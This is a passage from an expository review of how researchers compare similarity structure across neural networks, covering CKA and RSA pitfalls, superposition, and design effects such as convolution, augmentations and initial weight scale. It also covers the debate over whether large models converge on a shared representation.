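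When the stimuli are north, east, south and west, the activations for neighbouring directions have an inner product of sin φ cos φ. If φ is 0°, each stimulus activates one unit, and the inner product is 0. If φ is 45°, each stimulus activates two units at 0.71, and the inner product is 0.5. CKA between these two versions is 0.82, although neither has lost any information. In both, subtracting the activations of opposite units gives the stimulus's coordinates along two perpendicular axes, from which a later layer can calculate the direction exactly.

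The same thing happens in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The networks' units divided the circle of rotations in the same way but with different values of φ. The more two networks differed in φ, the lower their CKA (correlation of −0.91), but φ had no clear effect on how well a network reconstructed the images.

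The effect shrinks quickly as the number of units around the circle grows, provided each unit still responds to the same range of directions. Large networks can still show the effect, however, because training sometimes made 15 units line up along only four directions. The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat every direction alike, so the difference in φ could matter for a task in which north has a special role.

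### Features that share units

A network can represent more features than it has units by having features share units, which is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that RSA and CKA scores then depend on how each network arranges its features across its units, as well as on which features it has.

Suppose two networks each represent features 1, 2 and 3 with two units. In the first, feature 1 makes one unit positive, feature 3 makes the same unit negative, and feature 2 has the other unit to itself. In the second, features 2 and 3 share a unit in this way and feature 1 has its own. If the features seldom occur together, a later layer can distinguish all three in either network. Yet if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA between the networks is only 0.60.

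A second pair of networks has a separate unit for each feature. One network represents features 1, 2 and 3, and the other represents features 1, 2 and 4. Their CKA is 0.67, higher than the first pair's, even though they share only two of their three features. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in larger simulations.

When two networks pack the same F features into m units at random, their expected CKA score is about m/(m + F), or 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 units. Superposition can therefore make CKA too low as a measure of shared features, while comparing the networks on a small number of items can make it too high. We cannot tell from a single score how large either error is.

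The random formula assumes that the two networks pack their features independently, which may not be true of networks with similar designs or training. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested pairs of small networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Almost no unit in one network closely matched a unit in the other, even for features that both networks represented.

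A possible remedy is to first separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In Longon and colleagues' networks, this raised the unit-by-unit match for those with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for those with 8. Liu and colleagues also report that it improved agreement between two image models, DINO and CLIP. That evidence is weaker because they trained the autoencoders jointly to predict each model's activations from the other's, which could itself have increased the agreement.

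### Easy features that dominate the matrix

Networks that do different things can also look alike. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

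In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance in the representations, while the answer to the hard question explained only about 5%. The two answers were equally important to the task, and the network read both out in the same way.

A tenfold difference in variance has a large effect on CKA. If a representation contains only these two answers, its CKA with a network that represents only the easy answer is 10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995. With a network that represents only the hard answer, it is 1/√(10² + 1²) = 0.10. The harder task therefore has almost no effect on the similarity matrix, even though the network can do it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern for RSA in *Representation biases*. Trained networks that did both tasks looked very similar to those that did only the easy one. Networks trained on several hard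 tasks even looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than like each other.

The gap arises partly from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When the 2024 experimenters trained the network on the hard question before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because a network can compute the hard answer through different intermediate steps, which spread that answer's variance over more patterns. When they trained the network on the hard question first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. The similarity matrix can therefore depend on the order of training even when the network's final answers do not.

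### What a similarity matrix can establish

If two sets of vectors have the same similarity matrix, some rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. The matrix therefore determines which distinctions between items a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations) could make. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes RSA and CKA as measures of this kind of agreement, and notes they were never meant to establish that two systems have the same circuits.

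The matrix can also rule out some computations. The squared distance between items a and b is K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab. If this is zero at a layer that all the information has to pass through, no later layer can respond differently to the two items.

RSA cannot show which of the available distinctions the later layers use. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the representations, so two networks can have an RSA of 1 but use the same information differently. For example, two foragers with the same similarity matrix but opposite labels could make opposite predictions about every new item.

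*Contravariance Theory* (2026) accepts that RSA and CKA respond to factors irrelevant to the task, but argues that a correction can remove their effect and reveal a shared geometry in networks that solve hard tasks. Such a correction still requires a way to tell which parts of the representation matter to the task.

There may be no visible geometry to recover. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step of the calculation is systematic, but the encrypted values are designed to hide their contents from anyone without the key. Trained networks probably don't work this way, since the technique is too slow for many practical uses. But it shows that a system can compute with a feature that no simple comparison of its representations would reveal.

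Changing a network's activations and observing its output tests more directly which features the network uses. But researchers usually choose which activations to change by looking for strong patterns in the representations, so this test could also miss a feature as faint as the answer to the hard question.

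## What designers still decide: architecture, objective and initial weights

Once researchers can compare similarity structures, they can apply the first section's test to designers' choices. A network's architecture, training objective and initial weight scale all affect which inputs end up close together.

### Convolution makes shifted patterns alike

In a fully connected layer, each pixel has its own weights, so learning to detect a pattern in one corner of a picture does not help the layer detect it elsewhere. A convolutional layer applies a small filter with the same weights at every position in the picture, which is called weight sharing. Many convolutional networks later add up or average each filter's responses over all positions. This step, called pooling, discards most of the information about where a pattern was.

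The effect on similarity shows up even in pictures of six pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark:

- A = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the same bright pair further to the right
- C = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), two bright pixels with a gap

Compared pixel by pixel, A is more similar to C (an inner product of 1) than to B (0). Two filters can reverse this order. The first adds two neighbouring pixels and subtracts 1. The second adds the outer two of three neighbouring pixels, then subtracts the middle pixel and 1. After negative responses are set to 0 and each filter's responses are summed over all positions, A and B both become (1, 0) and C becomes (0, 1). A now has an inner product of 1 with B and 0 with C.

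Training would normally set the filters' weights, and different weights would put C somewhere else. But A and B would match whatever the weights were, apart from effects at the edges of the picture. The designer supplied that similarity by sharing the weights and pooling the responses. Convolution does not do the same for pictures that differ in rotation or colour.

Even an untrained convolutional network has a useful similarity structure. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier on the activations of a ResNet-18 whose random weights were left unchanged. The classifier correctly labelled 47.45% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 26.06% of those in a set of 102 flower species. Guessing would give about 10% and 1%. These results don't isolate the effect of weight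 sharing, since a classifier on raw pixels would also beat guessing. That would require a comparison with a second network that differed only in having separate weights at each position.

### How the contrastive loss uses altered copies

In contrastive learning, the training objective acts directly on the distances between representations. The network receives two altered copies of each image and learns to represent them similarly, while representing copies of different images differently. This method needs no labels. Designers choose the alterations, which usually include random cropping, flipping, blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey.

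Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give a common form of the loss. Let q and k⁺ be the vectors for two copies of the same image, and let each k⁻ be the vector for a copy of some other image, with every vector scaled to length 1. The loss is

L = −log [ e^(q·k⁺/τ) / ( e^(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ e^(q·k⁻/τ) ) ],

where the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when q moves closer to k⁺ or further from the other images.

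To see how an alteration changes distances, suppose the similarity of two pictures is (1 − m) times their match in shape plus m times their match in colour, where m is the share of the representation that encodes colour. Take a picture of a yellow flower, an altered copy of it, and an unrelated picture that matches the flower in neither shape nor colour, and let τ be 0.2.

If the alteration does not change colour, the two copies have a similarity of 1 for any m. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.007, so training does not favour shape over colour. If the alteration makes the copies differ in colour, their similarity is 1 − m. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻²·⁵) = 0.079 when m is 0.5 and 0.007 when m is 0, so training lowers m. A yellow flower and a red one of the same shape also have a similarity of 1 − m, so they become more similar as m falls. By choosing to alter colour, the designer has in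 effect decided that differences in colour should not count towards similarity.

### What colour changes do to flower species

Colour helps to distinguish species of flower, so classifying flowers is a good test of whether a network has kept information about colour. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the colour changes while training networks with SimSiam, a related method that pulls copies of an image together without pushing other images apart. With stronger changes, the representations held less information about colour, and accuracy on flowers fell.

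They also tested whether a linear classifier could recognise which of six orders a picture's red, green and blue channels were in. It was right only 24.66% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60.49% when they added a second objective that required the network to predict how the two copies differed in crop and colour settings. Adding only the colour prediction raised accuracy on flowers from 59.19% to 71.08%. With the second objective, a flower's nearest neighbours in the representation also depended more on its colour.

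In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) kept the network and the training images fixed and varied only the colour changes applied to the images. They trained the network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday categories, then tested a linear classifier on those categories and on flowers.

| Colour alterations in training | Everyday categories (%) | Flowers (%) |
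|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93 | 36.47 |
| Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | 41.96 | 36.96 |
| The same, plus random conversion to grey (the standard set) | 59.93 | 30.00 |
| Realistic changes of lighting | 47.31 | 42.75 |

The standard set raised accuracy on everyday categories by 18 points and lowered it on flowers by 6.5. Conversion to grey accounted for nearly all of both changes.

In a larger network trained on larger pictures, the standard alterations no longer reduced accuracy on flowers. They gave 93.16%, compared with 90.29% for realistic changes of lighting. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are enough to identify the species when the pictures are detailed. If so, the standard alterations could still have made the network represent flowers of different colours more similarly without making the species harder to tell apart.

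### What alterations do besides hiding a difference

Results on rotation only partly fit the idea that a network discards only what differs between its two copies of an image. Xiao and colleagues added random rotations to the alterations in MoCo, a contrastive method, and tested whether a linear classifier could recognise which of four orientations a picture was in. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, as expected. But when they rotated both copies by the same angle, accuracy was still only 45.5%, even though the copies never differed in rotation and the loss therefore did not reward ignoring it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that adjusting the input images does not easily remove the bias.

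*Feature Dropout* (2022) points out other conflicts between that idea and common practice. Designers routinely change the colours in pictures, even though many later tasks, such as identifying birds, depend on colour. If they only wanted a network to ignore colour, they could convert every picture to grey.

Part of the explanation is that alterations also block shortcuts. Two crops of the same photograph often have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about shape. Changing the colours prevents this. That would explain why accuracy on everyday categories was so much lower without the standard alterations, even though colour helps identify some of those categories, such as apples.

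A designer can also block the shortcut without discarding the information. Xiao and colleagues gave one network several output spaces, each sensitive to one alteration and insensitive to the rest, so the shared layers had to keep the information that all the spaces needed. The network recognised rotation with 65.2% accuracy. A version with separate spaces for colour and rotation raised accuracy at identifying 1,010 species of plants and animals from 36.2% to 44.0%.

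The effect of an alteration also depends on the loss. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* compares AlexNets trained with category labels, with labels plus the alterations used in contrastive training, and with the contrastive loss itself. Adding the alterations to training with labels did not improve the network's match to recordings from mouse visual cortex, so the alterations alone could not explain why the contrastive network matched better.

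### How labels pull a class together

Training with category labels acts on distances less directly. Lee and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which each class y has its own vector, c_y, that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. For an image with representation x, the loss is

L = −log [ e^(c_y·x) / Σ e^(c_k·x) ],

where the sum runs over all the classes. Training moves x towards the vector for its own class and away from the others. Images with the same label are all drawn towards the same vector, and therefore towards one another, even if they look nothing alike.

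Training tends to bring a network's representations of yellow and red flowers together if both are labelled "flower", and to separate them if they are labelled as different species. Someone chose the list of classes, but the label on each image is part of the data, so the resulting similarity is partly supplied and partly learned.

Alterations also matter in training with labels, because an altered copy keeps its original label. When Lee and colleagues added their task of predicting crops and colours to training with labels, accuracy on flowers rose from 76.09% to 78.22%.

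The loss does not encode how the classes relate to one another. Mistaking a lizard for a fern adds as much to the loss as mistaking it for a dog, if the network is equally confident in both mistakes. Any tendency to place lizards nearer to dogs than to ferns has to come from the images or from the rest of the design.

### Lazy and rich training

Training starts from random weights. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that a different random draw changes the coordinates of a representation but tends to preserve the angles between related items. The overall size of the initial weights can matter much more, because it affects whether training changes the similarity structure.

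The forager from the first section can illustrate this with a very small network. Let size be +1 for small and −1 for large, and let colour be +1 for red and −1 for green. Each feature passes through two weights, a and b, so the output is

f = a₁b₁ × size + a₂b₂ × colour.

When a small training step raises the output for one item, it also changes the output for others. The size of this effect is a kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel. For two items x and x′ it is

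K(x, x′) = s₁ × size × size′ + s₂ × colour × colour′, where s = a² + b² for each feature.

The numbers s₁ and s₂ determine how much each feature counts towards similarity, much like the forager's weights of 2 and 0.5. If both features start with b = 0 and a² = s₀, they initially count equally and the output is 0 for every item.

The network is then trained to output +1 for a small red item (edible) and −1 for a large red one (inedible), which requires a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂b₂ = 0. If the training steps are very small, a² − b² stays at its starting value of s₀ for each feature. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², s₁ ends at √(s₀² + 4), while s₂ remains s₀.

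| Starting value, s₀ | Size after training, s₁ | Colour after training, s₂ | Change for small green when a step raises small red by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.20 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Before training, the last column would be 0 in both rows. Both networks learn the two labels perfectly, but only the second comes to treat the two small items as alike.

The first network is in the lazy regime, where the kernel stays close to its starting value. The designer in effect supplies its similarity structure, because different labels would hardly change it. The second is in the rich regime, where training reshapes the kernel. If its labels had depended on colour instead of size, the values of 2.00 and 0.1 would have swapped. The data determine which feature matters, though the designer still chose the small starting value that allowed this.

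Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach gave a general condition in 2019. For squared error, training is lazy when

(starting error × curvature) / slope² is much less than 1.

The slope is how fast the outputs change as the weights change, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. When the ratio is small, the network can fit its labels before the slope, and therefore the kernel, changes much. In the forager's network, the ratio is 1/s₀, which is 0.1 for the first row of the table and 10 for the second.

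Designers can therefore make training lazier by enlarging the initial weights, or by multiplying the network's output by a large constant while keeping the initial output near 0. Widening the layers can have the same effect. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under one standard way of scaling the weights, the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

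The network that learned about canaries, salmon, oaks and roses started from tiny weights, which put it in the rich regime. With large initial weights and a wide hidden layer, it could have learned the same property lists while its hidden representations of the four items stayed almost equally different from one another.

The untrained ResNet-18's hidden representations stayed exactly at their starting values, and a linear classifier using them reached 47.45% on CIFAR-10. When Lee and colleagues first trained the same type of network with SimSiam on a different set of images, the classifier reached 82.35%. The gap shows how much a network can gain by changing the similarities it starts with, although a lazy network would not match the untrained one exactly, because the weights in all its layers still change slightly and those changes add up in the output.

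### Architecture, objective and data compared

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models all trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs, so differences in training images could not explain differences between the models. The models included convolutional networks, which slide filters over a picture, and transformers, which relate patches of the picture to one another. Some were trained with labels and others without them (self-supervised training).

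To measure how well the models fell into families, Wu and colleagues used

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread of the similarities.

This was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, so architecture and training method clearly affected the similarity structure even with the images held fixed. It was only 2.09 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a weighted sum of one model's activations can predict another's. The families may therefore differ more in how they arrange information than in what information they contain.

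Wu and colleagues then combined the scores into one measure, which raised d′ to 12.42. Under this measure, supervised models grouped by architecture, but self-supervised models formed a single group. A self-supervised convolutional network was closer to a self-supervised transformer than to a supervised convolutional network. This suggests that the objective can outweigh the architecture, but the evidence depends on the measure, since RSA alone roughly separated convolutional networks from transformers. The combined measure also strengthens links that several scores support, which tends to make groups tighter. Its higher d′ therefore does not mean that the families are three times as different.

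A larger comparison also found a strong effect of the objective. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the CKA of every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image sets. They calculated how well the scores on one set predicted those on another. The scores were most predictive among self-supervised models and less so among models trained with labels or image captions. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors. But these were ready-made models whose objectives, sizes and training data often varied together, so the study was less controlled than Wu and colleagues' was. It also measured how stable the similarity between models was across image sets rather than how high it was, and two models can be consistently unlike each other.

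Other studies changed the training images and kept the architecture the same. They measured how well a network's activations predicted brain responses, so they could miss changes in similarity that didn't affect those predictions. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, ResNet-50 networks trained on varied photographs predicted responses in the human brain better than one trained only on faces. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reports results for two architectures and four collections of images. Training on ImageNet's 1 million images gave better predictions of neurons' responses than training on 3.5 billion Instagram images. A third collection paired its images with text instead of categories, so the training objective probably changed too.

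In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the architecture, training recipe and image type separately within DINOv3, a family of self-supervised transformers. The largest models trained on the most human-centred images were the most similar to the brain, so the match depended on both the design and the data. The models matched early sensory areas first and prefrontal areas only after much more training.

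### Tuning networks on human judgements of similarity

Designers can also supply similarities on purpose. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) because vision models often captured the similarity between two breeds of dog but not broader similarities, such as that between a dog and a fish. ViT-B, a standard image classifier, represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

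They started from an existing set of human judgements in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. There were too few judgements to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers used them in stages:

1. They took a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation of its representations, plus a shift, to reproduce people's choices and their uncertainty. This model became the teacher.
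2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet and grouped the pictures into clusters by their representations.
3. They used the clusters to draw new sets of three pictures, in which two were usually more closely related than the third.
4. They used the teacher's distances to give each possible answer a probability.
5. They trained other vision models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The loss in the last step was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's. Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a fish and a fern. The teacher gives a probability of 0.7 that the fern is the odd one out, 0.2 for the fish and 0.1 for the lizard. A student that gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, in the same order, has a loss of 0.34. It can reduce the loss by moving the lizard closer to the fish and further from the fern.

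The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out judgements, where people's own consistency limited the maximum to 66.67%. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on new judgements, collected at different levels of detail. The table gives the range of scores across models, and guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures to compare | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
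|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.09–57.38 | 65.70–68.56 | 61.92 |
| From within one category | 46.04–62.92 | 58.93–62.92 | 65.92 |

The models could score higher than the level of agreement among people because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often chose differently. Tuning helped most on broad comparisons. On comparisons within a category, one self-supervised model scored 62.92% before tuning, and no model scored higher afterwards. On a third kind of question, which tested the boundary between two categories, models trained with labels were already close to the human level and had little room to improve.

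The tuned models also became less certain on the broad comparisons that took people longer. The correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose to about 0.5, from a range of −0.01 to 0.18 before tuning. Inside the networks, pictures from the same category moved closer together and pictures from unrelated broad categories moved apart. Lizards, for example, ended up near other animals.

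These changes usually helped with ordinary image tasks as well. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested classification from a single labelled example per class, which depends heavily on similarity. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image set, in one case to 2.7 times its earlier level. Every model also became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Some of these gains may have come from the teacher's own training rather than the human judgements, since the students learned from both at once.

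## Whether differently designed networks arrive at the same structure

If networks with different designs end up with the same similarity structure, the differences between their designs can't have supplied it. Researchers can therefore learn something about where that structure comes from by comparing existing models, without retraining them.

This inference has a gap, because differently designed networks still have features in common. For example, another model whose tokeniser splits years into single digits could well represent 1735 and 1835 as similar, as Gemma does, but only because both teams chose that kind of tokeniser. Developers also tend to train large models on overlapping collections of web pages, using a small number of objectives. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have appeared more often as applied deep learning scaled up and converged on best practices,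 so some of the agreement may come from those practices. Agreement therefore shows only that the shared structure doesn't depend on the design features that vary among the networks compared.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. They argue that photographs and sentences both result from the same underlying events, so a network that models either well enough should end up modelling the events. They expect scale to increase convergence because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, and a larger network is more likely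 to find one that suits many.

Their mathematical argument uses an idealised contrastive learner. Let P(x, x′) be the probability that events x and x′ occur close together. A learner that fits its data perfectly gives the pair an inner product of

log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))],

apart from a scale factor and a constant. This is the pointwise mutual information that also appeared in word2vec. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so the two learners have the same similarity matrix. Real captions break this assumption, since "a dog" fits many pictures, and Huh and colleagues expected agreement to be lower in such cases.

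Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured what fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared (mKNN), using the best-matching pair of layers. The overlap rose as the language models got better at predicting text, but it was still low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. At 0.135, an average of 1.35 of an item's 10 neighbours matched.

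### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on the same 1,024 items with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They calibrated the scores by shuffling the items to remove the effects of width and depth. After calibration, linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items were nearby, but did not agree on the distances between those items.

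Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not necessarily on a global geometry. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour.

All 29 models were transformers, so the agreement can't show that architecture is unimportant. The models differed mainly in size, training objective and whether they learned from images or text.

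### What happens with millions of items

Koepke and colleagues argue that an item's nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 are not very close to it. The picture nearest to one of a car might show a different kind of vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest picture may show another car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes the same make of car in a different pose, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

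When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged sets. The image–text overlap stayed stable when k was always 1% of the set. Gröger and colleagues had used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so by this standard they had measured coarse agreement too.

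The link with capability also depended on the size of the neighbourhood. With a million items, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better on the 10 nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. When capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did. With two capability measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The evidence that convergence has stalled therefore depends on how capability is measured.

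Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions leave out too much by using captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which uses the order of all the distances. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently, although one model wrote all the captions and may have left out the same kinds of detail each time. The conclusion is also complicated by their results within single categories, where RSA reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than across all the photographs.

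### Separating neighbours from distances

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers all the items and depends on the sizes of their similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement mixes up these two differences. Separating them required a global score that ignores the sizes of distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. The calibrated tree overlap and mKNN scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

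You and colleagues then asked how much agreement remains if distances must match too. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its distances in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The last two columns give the average calibrated score as a percentage of its value when distances don't count.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept (%) | Tree overlap kept (%) |
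|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The formula makes the scores fall as τ shrinks. The more informative result is that their rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that larger models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

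### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reached different conclusions partly because they applied tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Some of the tests, from strongest to weakest, are:

- the same distances between all items, apart from overall scale, which a CKA of 1 requires;
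- the same order of all the distances, which an RSA of 1 requires;
- the same k nearest neighbours, or the same spanning tree, neither of which implies the other.

The stretched rectangle from the section on measurement keeps the order of its distances but not their relative sizes, so it fails only the strongest test. Tests ordered by strength form a lattice if any two have a weakest test stronger than both and a strongest test weaker than both. Under the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, the full set of tests that two models pass describes what they share, and training conditions determine which tests independently trained models pass reliably. The first claim is close to a definition, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from Shi and colleagues' reruns of the earlier comparisons.

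They first looked at the spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping that link in would shorten the tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of nearest-neighbour overlap. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but the results did not establish that this agreement increased with model size. This weakens You and colleagues' case for global convergence.

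At least part of the collapse on large sets has a similar explanation. With k fixed, adding items brings each item's k nearest neighbours closer, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Shi and colleagues measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs with k = 10. Each doubling of the set lowered the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting weights. A finer test therefore lowers the score mainly for models that differ in fine detail, which on balance supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion.

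Shi and colleagues' most important challenge concerns calibration. When researchers report the best CKA over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance level (those that use the most dimensions) sets the calibration threshold, even if a different pair gave the best score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can remove or reverse a rise in CKA. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

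| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

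That conclusion is fair, but the new evidence does not strongly support convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. How the vectors were prepared mattered even more. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without that limit, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. So even the rise in shared neighbours, which had survived calibration, depends on whether the analyst limits extreme activations.

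Shi and colleagues looked for a rising curve that would convert a vision model's distances into a language model's while keeping them in the same order. At the median, the best curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did, so most of the remaining disagreement is about which items are closer, not the sizes of the distances.

### When training must recover the same structure

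A representation is identifiable if the training data determine it, apart from harmless changes such as rotations. The idealised contrastive learner's representation is identifiable because the probabilities fix its whole similarity matrix. Other results show that identification can require a lot of data and that a design choice can easily prevent it.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied two linear networks of the same design that learn one rule from separate sets of noisy examples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and let S be the strength of the rule relative to the noise. For α above 1, the correlation between the two hidden representations is

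ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)).

If S is 1, the correlation is 0.09 at α = 1.1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. With enough data, the networks agree because both approach the same rule, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests. But more data can also reduce agreement. A separate formula for α below 1 gives a correlation of 0.17 at α = 0.5, so the correlation falls as α approaches 1 before it rises again. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and on real data, and also found that networks that generalised better did not always agree more closely.

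Shi and colleagues prove that even unlimited data may not determine a network's weights. They studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it. In the simplest case, the network multiplies a number by e to get its hidden activation, then by w to get its output. Any e and w with ew = 1 reconstruct the input perfectly, so no amount of data can distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0.5).

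In a network with several hidden units, rescaling one unit can change which items are nearest neighbours without changing any output. Suppose three items have hidden representations O = (0, 0), P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1.5), so that P is nearest to O. Doubling the first unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same but moves P to (2, 0), so Q is now nearest to O.

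The training method determines which of these solutions the network reaches. With very small steps, training keeps e² − w² at its starting value, as it did for the weights in the forager's network. If that value is λ, then e² ends at (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2. For example, if λ = 3.75, e ends at 2, however many examples the network sees. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to e² + w², which is 4.25 for (2, 0.5) and 2 for (1, 1), so it favours (1, 1) from any start. By the test in the first section, a designer who uses weight decay has partly supplied the similarity structure.

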